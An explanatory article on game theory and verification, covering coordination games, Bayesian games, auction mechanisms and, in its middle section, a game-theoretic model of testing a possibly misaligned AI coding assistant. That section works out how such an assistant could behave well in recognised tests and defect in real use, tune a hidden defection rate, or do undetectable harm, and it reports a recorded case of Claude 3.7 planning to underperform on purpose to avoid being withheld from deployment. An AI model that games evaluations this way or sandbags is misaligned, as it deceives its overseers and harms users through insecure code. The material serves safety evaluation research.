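# Bayesian and psychological games as models of strategic reasoning in AI systems

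## Games, beliefs and formal verification

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists apply it to auctions and bargaining, and computer scientists to software agents, robots and self-driving cars that have to act among others with their own goals. The standard theory assumes that players know one another's goals and care only about outcomes. Bayesian games model players who are unsure what the others want, and psychological games model players who also care about what somebody expected to happen. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, argue that autonomous machines will need this kind of psychological reasoning to deal safely with people, and have extended a verification tool to handle it.

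### A game solved by hand

Ann and Bob have lost each other in a department store and cannot phone. Each can go to the coffee bar or to the main exit. Both love coffee, so meeting at the bar is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at the exit is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. The economist Thomas Schelling made the department store example famous in 1960, and the payoffs come from a coordination game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015).

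| | Bob: coffee bar | Bob: exit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: coffee bar** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: exit** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann's payoff comes first in each cell. The table gives all that a game of this form needs: the players, each player's actions, and each player's payoff (or utility) for every combination of actions. Ann and Bob choose without seeing each other's choice.

A player's strategy is either pure, meaning a single action, or mixed, meaning a lottery over actions. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player. A player's expected utility under a profile is the sum of their payoffs in all the cells, each weighted by the probability of landing in that cell. If Ann goes to the bar with probability p and Bob with probability q, each has an expected utility of 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

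A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Ann expects 3q from the bar and 1 − q from the exit, so the bar is better for her when q is above 1/4, the exit is better when q is below 1/4, and she is indifferent at exactly 1/4. Bob's calculation is the same with p in place of q. If Bob is certain to go to the bar, Ann's best response is the bar, and Bob's best response to that is also the bar, so both going there is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, both going to the exit is an equilibrium. Ann will mix only if her two actions have the same expected payoff, which requires q = 1/4. Bob is then mixing as well, which requires p = 1/4. So there is one more equilibrium, in which each goes to the bar with probability 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 3/4.

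That last equilibrium looks perverse, since both prefer the bar but mostly go to the exit. This happens because, under the indifference condition, Bob's probabilities must leave Ann indifferent and so depend on her payoffs. Other games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Any predictable player loses, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players may mix, a result that the encyclopedia article *Game theory* places among the founding steps of the field.

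Game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy means. Some take it to mean that the player chooses an action at random. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, take its probabilities to describe the opponents' uncertainty about a choice that the player may have made deliberately.

### What the standard model takes for granted

The solution above depends on two assumptions. One is that the payoffs in the table are common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge when everybody knows it, and common knowledge when everybody also knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

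The difference between mutual knowledge and common knowledge can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a picnic. Suppose two of the diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face except his or her own, so everybody can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe. At the first ring nobody moves. At the second, both messy diners reach for a napkin, because each has reasoned that if the other were the only messy one, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Everyone already knew what the cook announced, but before the announcement neither messy diner knew that the other knew it, and the inference needs that knowledge.

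In a Bayesian game, payoffs need not be common knowledge. Each player has private information, which the theory represents as a "type", and chooses an action based on beliefs about the other players' types. For example, Ann might assign a probability of one half to Bob having given up coffee. The economist John Harsanyi, who introduced these models in 1967–68, argued that any uncertainty about the structure of a game, such as which actions each player can take, can be restated as uncertainty about payoffs.

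The other assumption is that payoffs depend only on what the players do. An empty coffee bar is worth 0 to Ann whether she went there on a hunch or was certain that Bob would be waiting. Psychological games relax this assumption by letting a player's payoff depend on beliefs as well as actions. If Ann simply cares about Bob's happiness, a modeller can adjust her payoffs in the table and still use an ordinary game. But a fixed number in the table can't represent her disappointment, because its size depends on how likely she thought a meeting was, and in equilibrium that probability is part of the solution.

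### Beliefs about beliefs

Ann's belief about where Bob will go is a first-order belief. Her belief about where Bob expects her to go is a second-order belief, her belief about where Bob thinks she expects him to go is a third-order belief, and the whole sequence is her belief hierarchy. Ann should go to the bar only if she thinks the chance of finding Bob there is above 1/4. Bob, if he is rational, will go only if he thinks the chance of finding Ann there is above 1/4. So to predict where Bob will go, Ann has to consider where he expects her to go, then where he thinks she expects him to go, and so on without end.

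The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attaches probabilities to a hierarchy for this game. Told as a story about the department store, Ann considers three possibilities:

| Bob's choice | Bob's belief that Ann goes to the bar | Ann's probability |
|---|---|---|
| coffee bar | certain | 0.5 |
| coffee bar | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| exit | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Ann's first-order belief that Bob goes to the bar is 0.9, the sum of the rows where he does. She expects 2.7 from the bar and 0.1 from the exit, so she goes to the bar. Her second-order belief gives equal probability to Bob being certain of her and to Bob doubting her.

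In the middle row, Bob goes to the bar although he assigns a probability of only 0.2 to Ann's being there. This is a mistake, because his expected payoff is 0.6 from the bar and 0.8 from the exit. Ann therefore believes with probability 0.6 that Bob chooses rationally. Game theorists define a second-order belief over pairs of a choice and a belief because this probability can't be worked out from separate lists of Bob's possible choices and beliefs.

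A hierarchy is coherent when its levels agree with each other. Ann's second-order belief in the table above implies a probability of 0.9 that Bob goes to the bar, so her first-order belief must also be 0.9. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also require each player to believe that the others' beliefs are coherent, that the others believe this of everyone else, and so on. Coherent beliefs need not be accurate, so Ann's beliefs can be coherent even if Bob is at the exit. A psychological equilibrium also requires the beliefs to match what the players actually do.

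It is strange to attribute an infinite hierarchy of beliefs to a person or a machine. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this by treating the levels as beliefs that people have reason to hold, whether or not they ever think them through. Harsanyi's types offer a mathematical solution, since one type can encode a whole hierarchy in a small table like Ann's.

In an ordinary game, only Ann's first-order belief enters her expected payoff, and her higher-order beliefs matter because they help her predict Bob. In a psychological game, higher-order beliefs can enter the payoff directly. For example, if Ann feels guilty about going to the exit when she thinks Bob expects her at the bar, her second-order belief lowers her payoff from going to the exit.

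### What a verifier can check

In computer science, verifying a system means showing that a mathematical model of it has a stated property. The model usually consists of states and rules for moving between them. The property, or specification, is a precise statement such as "the car and the pedestrian are never on the crossing at the same moment". In model checking, a program covers every behaviour the model allows and either confirms the property or finds a violation, whereas testing examines only some behaviours. Probabilistic model checkers also compute how likely an event is, so the property can be a bound on the chance of a collision. A property can also be verified by mathematical proof, which can cover infinitely many cases at once, such as an auction with any number of bidders.

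*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) reports that engineers now routinely use model checking and automated theorem proving for hardware and embedded controllers, but that systems that include autonomous robots or human users remain a challenge. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to assume about the other agents. The cautious assumption is that they will do their worst. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would do best to stay locked in the garage if every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger. Rational verification instead assumes that agents pursue their own goals, and checks which properties hold when all of them play an equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool that takes as input a model of the system, a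 goal for each agent and a claim about equilibrium behaviour.

"Verifying a game" can mean at least three different things, and the department store is small enough to show all of them.

**Is a given profile an equilibrium?** This is the easiest question to settle. In a one-shot game, it is enough to check whether any player gains by switching to a single action, because the payoff from a mixed deviation is an average of the payoffs from single actions. All the actions a player uses must give that player the same payoff, and no unused action may give a higher one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that this test also works for psychological games, provided that the beliefs match the strategies. The profile "Ann to the bar, Bob to the exit" fails because Ann gets 0 and could get 1 by switching. The quarter-quarter profile passes because both actions give each player 3/4.

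Finding the best equilibrium requires a search and a standard for what counts as best. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mostly use social welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, which is 6 at the coffee bar, 2 at the exit and 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium. Their method goes through the possible supports, where a support is the set of actions that have positive probability under a strategy. Two players with two actions each have 9 combinations of supports, and with ten actions each they have more than a million. Kwiatkowska and colleagues accept that this kind of search is efficient only for small games.

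A safety property can hold in one equilibrium of a game and fail in another. Suppose an equilibrium counts as safe if Ann and Bob meet with probability at least 0.9. They meet for certain in both pure equilibria, but in the mixed equilibrium they meet with probability 1/16 + 9/16, or 0.625, which is below the threshold. A designer who computes only the best equilibrium therefore has no guarantee of safety unless something, such as a convention or an instruction, steers the players towards it.

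The survey *Rational verification* defines the problem as checking whether a property holds in some or in all equilibria. One unsafe equilibrium refutes a claim that all are safe, but ruling out every unsafe one can take a great deal of computation. *On computational tractability for rational verification*, by Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, compares ordinary model checking with checking over equilibria for properties in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what "always" or "eventually" holds. Ordinary model checking needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while checking the same kind of property over equilibria needs, in the worst case, time that grows doubly exponentially. For multi-round games with simultaneous moves and chance, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call finding all equilibria generally intractable, and their algorithm looks for one that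 is best at each state.

Model checking gives an answer about the model, which may differ from the real game. Suppose that the real Bob has a taxi waiting, and that being at the exit is worth 4 to him whether or not Ann turns up. He can never get more than 3 at the coffee bar, so he goes to the exit, and the only equilibrium of the real game has both of them there. The analysis of the original table is still correct, but Ann, who trusted it, is waiting alone at the bar. A model can also leave out an action, or assume that players choose rationally when they do not. Model checking cannot detect any of these errors, because the program has only the model to work on. Bayesian and psychological games can bring a model closer to real players, but a Bayesian game needs probabilities for what the players do not know, and a psychological game needs a formula for how expectations change payoffs. Errors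 in these inputs carry over to any guarantee based on them.

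## Testing an AI system whose goals are unknown

Suppose a company has built a coding assistant but is not sure what goal it learned in training. The assistant may aim to write secure code, or it may have a goal that insecure code serves better. The company can test the assistant before release. How much it can learn from clean results depends on how an assistant with the bad goal would behave in a test, which in turn depends on what the company will do with the results. The company cannot model this problem with a single payoff table because it does not know the assistant's payoffs.

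### Types, priors and the move by nature

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, argued that game theory had made slow progress on such problems because they involve an endless hierarchy of beliefs, which here starts with each player's beliefs about the other's payoffs. A modeller could write a probability distribution for every level, each defined over the distributions at the level below, but Harsanyi thought this would be hopelessly cumbersome and proposed a construction that needs only one distribution.

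A Bayesian game has players, actions, types, a prior and payoffs. A type is everything private to a player that is relevant to the game: goals, resources, and information about the others. The prior assigns a probability to every combination of types, and payoffs depend on both types and actions. A strategy specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for each type the player might have.

Before anyone acts, "nature", a chance device with no goals, draws a type for each player from the prior. Players see only their own type, but they all know the prior. The rules of the game are therefore common knowledge again, and players don't know only the other players' types, much as a card player knows the deck but not the other hands. This turns uncertainty about payoffs into uncertainty about a chance event, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

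A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a plan for every type of every player such that no type gains in expectation by deviating alone. With two players, write s₁ and s₂ for their plans, u₁ for player 1's payoff and p(t₂ | t₁) for the probability that a player 1 of type t₁ gives to player 2's having type t₂. Player 1's plan passes the test if, for every type t₁ and every alternative action a,

Σ p(t₂ | t₁) · u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂) ≥ Σ p(t₂ | t₁) · u₁(a, s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂),

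where both sums run over player 2's types. The same must hold for player 2.

In the department store example, suppose Ann now thinks there is a probability of one half that Bob has given up coffee. If Bob still drinks it, his payoffs are the same as before. If he has given it up, he gets −1 at the bar whether or not Ann is there, while at the exit he gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for Ann and the coffee-drinking Bob to go to the bar and the other Bob to go to the exit, because nobody gains by switching. Ann expects 1.5 from the bar and 0.5 from the exit. The coffee-drinking Bob gets 3 and would get 0 at the exit. The other Bob gets 0 and would get −1 at the bar. This remains an equilibrium until Ann's probability that Bob has given up coffee passes 3/4.

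To work out her best choice, Ann has to consider what each of the two possible Bobs would do, even though only one of them is in the store. Likewise, what the company learns from a clean test record depends on what a harmful assistant would have done in the same tests, even if the company's assistant is harmless.

In Harsanyi's second description of the lottery, chance draws each player from a population containing every type. For the assistant, the natural population is all the systems that the same training process might have produced. Nobody has such a population to count, so the prior is a judgement. Harsanyi also recognised that the assumption of a shared prior does not always fit players' beliefs, and later economists have challenged it more strongly.

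A plan fixed in advance is enough when everyone moves once and at the same time, but the company sees test results before it decides whether to release the system. For games played in stages, game theorists use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies the players' strategies and a belief at each point where a player has to choose. From each such point on, the player's strategy must be the best one given that belief, which rules out threats the player would not carry out. The beliefs must follow from the prior and the strategies by Bayes' rule, except after an event to which the strategies give probability zero. Bayes' rule is undefined in that case, so the modeller has to supply a belief.

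### A thousand clean tests

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use the coding assistant to show how much a test result depends on such assumptions. In each test or real task, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing vulnerable code. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it sees no defection. If released, the assistant faces 10,000 real tasks. The prior probability that it is misaligned is 50%, and an aligned assistant always complies.

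An aligned assistant is certain to pass, so by Bayes' rule the odds of misalignment after a clean record equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability that a misaligned assistant passes.

A misaligned assistant that defects on 1% of tasks, whatever the company does, has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of passing 1,000 tests without defecting. If the odds that an assistant is misaligned start out even, a clean record therefore lowers them to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this argument the naïve safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes a fixed rate of defection, which a clean record can't confirm.

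If the assistant can tell tests from real tasks and only real tasks count towards its payoff, a misaligned assistant does best to comply in every test and defect on every real task. Both types then always pass, so the odds stay even and the company learns nothing about the assistant's goals. A pass does show that the assistant can write secure code.

Suppose finally that tests and real tasks look identical to the assistant, and that it carries no memory from one to the next. It then has to defect with the same probability p on all of them. Kovařík and colleagues give a misaligned assistant a payoff of 1 for each defection in real use, and in their simplest case 0 both for complying and for never being released. Its expected payoff is

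(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

the probability of passing times the expected number of defections afterwards. A higher p means more defections in use and a smaller chance of getting there. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is 1/1,001. At that rate a misaligned assistant passes with probability 0.37, and a company that sees a clean record should still put the probability of misalignment at 0.37/1.37, or about 27%.

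| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Expected defections in use, given misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on 1% of all tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004 |
| Can tell tests from use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell them apart | 37% | 27% | 3.7 |

Kovařík and colleagues give the odds for the fixed rate, and for indistinguishable tasks they give the 37% and "an average of 10 security vulnerabilities". The 27% and the last column are not in the paper but are calculated from its assumptions. The 10 is the average for a misaligned assistant that the company has released, while the 3.7 also counts the 63% of cases in which the tests catch the assistant and it does no real tasks.

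The paper gives a fairly hopeful reading of the indistinguishable case, in which testing has a substantial chance of exposing a misaligned system and also restrains one that gets through. Both claims hold in the model, but a 27% chance of misalignment is still high after a thousand clean results, and more tests would not reduce it. With 100,000 tests, a misaligned assistant's best defection rate falls to about 1 in 100,000, and it still passes with probability 0.37. The extra tests do cut the expected defections after release from 10 to 0.1.

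These results are also sensitive to the payoff that a misaligned assistant gets from complying, which the calculation set to exactly 0. Kovařík and colleagues show that if this payoff is u, the best rate of defection is 1 − (1,000/1,001)/(1 − u). If u is 0.001, so that secure code is worth a thousandth as much to the assistant as vulnerable code, the formula gives a negative number and the assistant never defects. If u is −0.01, the best rate is about 1.1%, and a misaligned assistant passes about once in 57,000 attempts. An evaluator has no way of measuring this payoff, yet a shift of about a hundredth in it is enough to take the tests from never catching a misaligned assistant to almost always catching it.

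### Would the company keep to its policy?

So far the company's policy has been fixed, and the assistant has responded to it. In an equilibrium, the policy must also be the company's best choice after it sees the results. Checking this requires payoffs for the company, which the example lacks. Suppose the company gains 1 from a secure piece of code and loses L from a vulnerable one.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from use and defects in a test, the company learns that it is misaligned but defects on only one task in 1,001. Refusing to release it then makes sense only if L is above 1,000. After a clean record, the probability of misalignment is 27% and the company expects one defection in about 3,700 tasks, so release makes sense only if L is below about 3,700. Between those values, the company's policy and the assistant's behaviour each make sense given the other. If L is below 1,000,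 the company would want to release even an assistant it had caught defecting, and an assistant that foresaw this would have no reason to hold back. If the assistant can tell tests from use, a clean record leaves the probability of misalignment at one half, and release makes sense only if L is below 1.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) analyze a general version of this model in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. They assume the worst case, in which a misaligned system would rather not be released than be released and comply. Once released, it gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, so it never complies with a probability above R/(R + 1), and enough tests will almost surely expose it. If R = 9 and the system is released only if it passes every test, their formula gives a misaligned system a 13% chance of passing 10 tests and a 0.2% chance of passing 50.

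Testing can expose misaligned systems before release, which is called screening, and can make those that get through behave better, which is called disciplining. An evaluator who can commit to a policy in advance can use either effect, depending on the payoffs. Without commitment, the evaluator can still benefit from screening, but disciplining no longer adds anything to what the evaluator could get by releasing only aligned systems.

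Release can also be rational when alignment is in serious doubt. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models the decision to delegate as an expected-value calculation based on an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of problems it can reach. It finds cases in which a misaligned but capable agent is a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who does not know whether an AI adviser means to help or harm. The designer limits the adviser's information and discretion without trying to detect its intent, which bounds the damage if the adviser is harmful.

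### Imperfect recall

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it can forget information it once had. The loss is extreme in the evaluation game because the assistant cannot tell whether it has already acted. Chen and colleagues remark that this assumption is strange for people but natural for software, which an operator can copy or reset to an earlier state. Forgetting can also be useful outside testing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about everyone else.

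Such players can reach different decisions depending on whether they plan in advance or reconsider midway, even if they learn nothing surprising and are rational by ordinary standards. Ariel Rubinstein and Michele Piccione showed this in 1997 with a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit. The 1/1,001 above is the best rate for an assistant that plans in advance. Chen and colleagues justify planning in advance by citing proofs that some ways of forming beliefs and evaluating choices midway lead back to the original plan. They assume that a sophisticated system would use one of them.

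Randomising the number of tests, like forgetting, can keep a system uncertain about whether a task is real. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, the first task is real only one time in a thousand. Under the worst-case payoffs, a misaligned system that remembers everything still does best by defecting at once, because waiting risks a release in which it has to comply. But the scheme works only if the company is committed to it. The number of tests has a maximum, and the task after the last possible test must be real, so a misaligned system will defect there. Reasoning back from that point, Chen and colleagues prove that if the system has perfect recall and the company cannot commit, the company does no better in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium than by deciding on its prior alone.

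### Different priors and missed defections

In the indistinguishable case, a thousand clean tests divide the odds of misalignment by about 2.7, whatever the prior. An evaluator who starts at 10% ends at 3.9%, and one who starts at 90% ends at 77%, so they still disagree widely. If a misaligned assistant defected in a fixed 1% of tests, the same record would bring both estimates below 0.04%. If it could recognise tests, neither evaluator would have any reason to change their estimate.

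The analysis so far assumes that the company notices every defection in a test. If it instead notices each one with probability d, independently of the others, a misaligned assistant passes with probability (1 − dp)¹⁰⁰⁰, and its best defection rate rises to 1/(1,001d). The table again uses a prior of 50%.

| Chance of noticing a defection | After a pass, if the rate is fixed at 1% | After a pass, if tasks are indistinguishable | Defections after release in the indistinguishable case |
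|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.004% | 27% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 27% | 20 |
| 10% | 27% | 27% | 100 |
| 1% | 48% | 27% | 1,000 |

The third column does not change, because a strategic assistant adjusts its rate to keep the risk of exposure constant. An evaluator who overestimates her vigilance will therefore estimate the probability of misalignment correctly but misjudge the harm by a factor of up to a hundred in this table. If the assistant's rate were fixed, she would misjudge the probability instead.

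Kovařík and colleagues model missed harm differently, by adding a third action, "pretend", which stands for the most a misaligned system can get without risking detection. The evaluator can't tell pretending from compliance. A misaligned assistant therefore never complies, since pretending is just as safe and worth more to it. The earlier formula still applies, with the payoff from pretending in place of u. It implies that if undetectable harm is worth even a thousandth of an open defection, a misaligned assistant never defects openly and always passes, so the company's belief about whether the assistant is misaligned stays at its prior. The clean record is then evidence only about the kinds of harm that the tests can detect.

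### How well can models recognise a test?

Real systems can presumably distinguish tests from real use, but imperfectly. In a model that Kovařík and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, each task either gives no clue or shows for certain whether it is a test. If real tasks are often recognizable, a misaligned system may do best to comply whenever it is in doubt. The company then learns nothing from a clean record, however many tests it runs. If real tasks are seldom recognizable but tests often are, the tests that give no clue can still expose the system. Chen and colleagues find that screening can work despite clues if every observation possible in real use also occurs in tests with at least some minimum probability. Under their worst-case payoffs, enough tests will then identify a misaligned system almost surely, provided the evaluator can commit. An evaluator therefore needs to know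 how closely the tests cover real conditions before she can judge how strongly a thousand passes support trusting the system.

There is less empirical evidence than the theory requires. Kovařík and colleagues, who wrote most of their paper before May 2025, judged models' scores to be above trivial but unimpressive on the available benchmarks of situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances), and expected them to rise. They also reproduce a case that the evaluation company Apollo Research recorded with Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that good results in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers, then noted that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted correct ones. Because it did so as a result of recognising the test, the case is weak evidence about what the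 model would do where it saw no sign of one.

One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and benchmark scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to the much more capable models of late 2026. For the calculation, the evaluator needs current figures for how often a model labels tests as tests and how often it mislabels real tasks as tests. If both rates are 90%, the model cannot tell the two apart. She also needs to know whether the model's behaviour changes with the label.

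### Systems that do not maximise anything

Language models are inconsistent, and they may not have a stable payoff to maximise or be able to settle on a rate of 1 in 1,001. Kovařík and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a system that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars had no desires, yet it switched to a low-emission mode during tests. Some weeds have come to resemble the crops they grow among because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to keep replication rates low by checking them during particular episodes, and the population evolved to replicate fast at all other times.

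The reply is persuasive for behaviour that differs between tests and use, since the diesel software and the digital organisms both behaved that way without any reasoning. It is less persuasive for the exact rate when the two are indistinguishable. Selection needs many rounds to tune a behaviour. A test suite that a company runs once before release provides hardly any selection, though training that repeatedly rewards good evaluation results could provide a great deal.

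The figure of 3.7 expected defections is an upper bound even if the misaligned assistant is not a maximiser, provided that it defects at the same rate in tests and in use. It is the highest value that (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p can take, so an assistant with any other defection rate, whether from confusion or chance, causes less expected harm. The probability of misalignment after a pass can, however, exceed 27%. An assistant that defects once in 10,000 tasks passes 90% of the time, which leaves the probability of misalignment at 48%, although it causes only 0.9 expected defections.

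The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats the choice of assumptions as an open research problem. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, lists three ways to predict what powerful systems will do: extrapolate from present models, compute the best strategies of players with unlimited computing power, or compute those of players with limited computing power. AISI asks whether behavioural economics or another field offers a fourth. It also cites Chen and colleagues' use of imperfect recall to model a system that is only partly aware of its situation, and asks how such awareness would change a debate between AI systems judged by a human. Another open problem is how to account for actions that the modeller has failed to list. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that an employer who does not know everything a worker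 could do should offer a simple share of the output, but his proof assumes that no hidden action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. AISI asks what arrangement is best without that assumption.

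## Auctions and the verification of Bayesian games

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder bids without seeing the other bids. She knows what the item is worth to her (her type), but has only a probability distribution for what it is worth to anyone else. Governments sell radio spectrum through auctions, and broadcasters sell advertising slots. An auction designer who is wrong about how people will bid can lose a lot of money. Computer scientists have developed verification further for auctions than for any other Bayesian game.

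### Bidding half of one's value

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only bidders, and nature draws their values independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. If Ann has value v and bids b, she gains v − b if she wins and 0 if she loses. She gains nothing by bidding her full value, so she should bid less, but a lower bid is less likely to win.

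To find an equilibrium, suppose both bidders follow the same increasing rule β, so a bidder with value v bids β(v). If Ann has value v but bids as though it were z, she beats Bob whenever his value is below z, which has probability z. Her expected payoff is z(v − β(z)). In equilibrium, her best choice of z must be her real value, so the derivative v − β(z) − zβ′(z) is zero at z = v. That means β(v) + vβ′(v) = v. The left side is the derivative of vβ(v), so vβ(v) = v²/2, and each bidder bids half of their value.

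A zero derivative doesn't prove that half is best. A checker has to establish that no type gains from any other bid. If Bob bids half his value, a bid b of up to 1/2 beats him with probability 2b and earns Ann 2b(v − b) on average. Bidding v/2 earns her v²/2. The difference is

v²/2 − 2b(v − b) = 2(b − v/2)²,

which is never negative. A bid above 1/2 wins for certain, but so does a bid of 1/2, which costs less. The argument is the same for Bob, so the check covers infinitely many types and bids. For a value of 0.8, the numbers are:

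| Ann's bid | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

### Auctions that reward honest reports

Most people find it hard to work out how far to shade a bid, so a designer may prefer an auction that does it for them. Suppose the auctioneer asks Ann and Bob for their values, gives the item to whoever reports the higher value, and charges the winner half of that report. If Bob reports honestly and Ann's value is v, a report of r earns her r(v − r/2) on average. This is (v − r)²/2 less than she would earn by reporting v, so she should report her true value.

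Economists call any such set of rules for turning reports or bids into outcomes and payments a mechanism. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest reporting is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. For every bidder i, true type t and false report t′, this requires

E[v(t, M(t, t₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(t, t₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[v(t, M(t′, t₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(t′, t₋ᵢ)].

Here M is the outcome the mechanism chooses, v is its value to a bidder of type t, pᵢ is her payment, and t₋ᵢ denotes the other bidders' types. The expectation is over those types, drawn from the prior, and over any randomness in the mechanism.

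Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is best against every possible set of reports from the others, and not only on average. It is not dominant in the halving auction. If Ann's value is 0.8 and she knows that Bob has reported 0.2, she should report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4. Honesty is dominant in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Ann's bid then determines whether she wins but not what she pays, and she wants to win exactly when Bob's bid is below her value. With uniform values, both auctions bring the seller 1/3 on average.

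### Machine-checked proof

Incentive properties are short to state, but their proofs can be long. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) gives a computer-checkable proof for a mechanism that is much harder to verify than the halving auction. Jason Hartline, Robert Kleinberg and Azarakhsh Malekian published the mechanism in 2011. It turns any algorithm that chooses an outcome from people's types into a mechanism that gives people reason to report those types honestly.

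The construction relies on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss that her presence causes to the others. With a single item, this is the second-price auction. Each bidder's report goes through the following steps:

1. The mechanism draws some imaginary bidders from the prior and places the real bidder's report among them at random.
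2. It draws an equal number of substitute types from the same prior, one for each bidder in the group.
3. It calculates how much each bidder in the group would value the algorithm's outcome, on average, if the algorithm received each substitute type in place of her own.
4. It uses VCG to match bidders with substitutes. The algorithm receives the substitute matched with the real bidder, who pays the VCG price.

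When a bidder's type is drawn from the prior and she reports it honestly, the substitute that reaches the algorithm also follows the prior. The values in step 3 assume that everyone else's input follows the prior, so these values are correct when the others are honest. Each bidder then faces an ordinary VCG mechanism with correct values, so honesty is her best choice.

To verify this, Barthe and colleagues wrote a bidder's payoff as a program and compared two runs of it. Her true type is the same in both, but she reports it honestly in one run and may report anything in the other. They had to prove that her payoff is at least as high in the honest run. Their tool breaks this claim into smaller logical conditions and passes them to automatic solvers, which proved all but three. They proved two routine conditions by hand in the proof assistant Coq. The third was that the substitutes follow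 the prior. To prove it, they used EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for comparing programs, to rewrite the mechanism's code step by step into a program that only draws a type from the prior.

The guarantee covers any number of bidders, any set of types, any prior and any algorithm the designer supplies. It relies on some standard facts about expected values, taken as axioms, and applies to an idealised mechanism that uses the exact averages in step 3. The main drawback is that an expert has to find the proof and write the program's annotations. Anyone can then check the proof automatically, without understanding it.

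Barthe and colleagues hope that such proofs will also persuade participants. In Denver and New Orleans, officials told parents that listing schools in their true order of preference was the best strategy, but few parents believed it. Nearly 20% of applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology obviously misreported their preferences, although honesty was a dominant strategy. A proof certificate would help a software bidder because it can run the checker before it bids. Whether a certificate would help the parents is less clear, because they would have to trust the checker instead of the officials.

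### Numerical search with a bound

VCG has drawbacks when there are several items. Suppose one bidder would pay 10 for item A and another would pay 10 for item B, each wanting only that item. A third would pay 10 for the pair but nothing for a single item. VCG gives the items to the first two bidders. The others get a total value of 10 whether or not the first bidder takes part, so she pays nothing. The same is true of the second bidder, so the seller earns nothing even though the third would have paid 10.

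Many combinatorial auctions, which sell several items together, use first-price or other payment rules under which honest bidding is not optimal. Researchers have solved only a few small cases by hand, because the differential equation for a two-bidder auction becomes a difficult system of equations. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) uses a computer search to find an approximate equilibrium and then bounds its error. In an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no type of any bidder can gain more than ε, on average, by changing her bid.

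Earlier algorithms simplified the auction before solving it, for example by allowing only certain kinds of strategy. Bosshard and colleagues warn that this can produce "false precision", because the algorithm doesn't check deviations that the simplification has removed. In the extreme case, the simplified auction allows only bids of zero, and the algorithm reports an exact equilibrium, with ε = 0. In the two-bidder auction with ties decided by a coin toss, a bidder who values the item at 1 would expect 1/2 from bidding zero. In the original auction she could bid a tiny amount and get almost 1, so the true ε is about 1/2.

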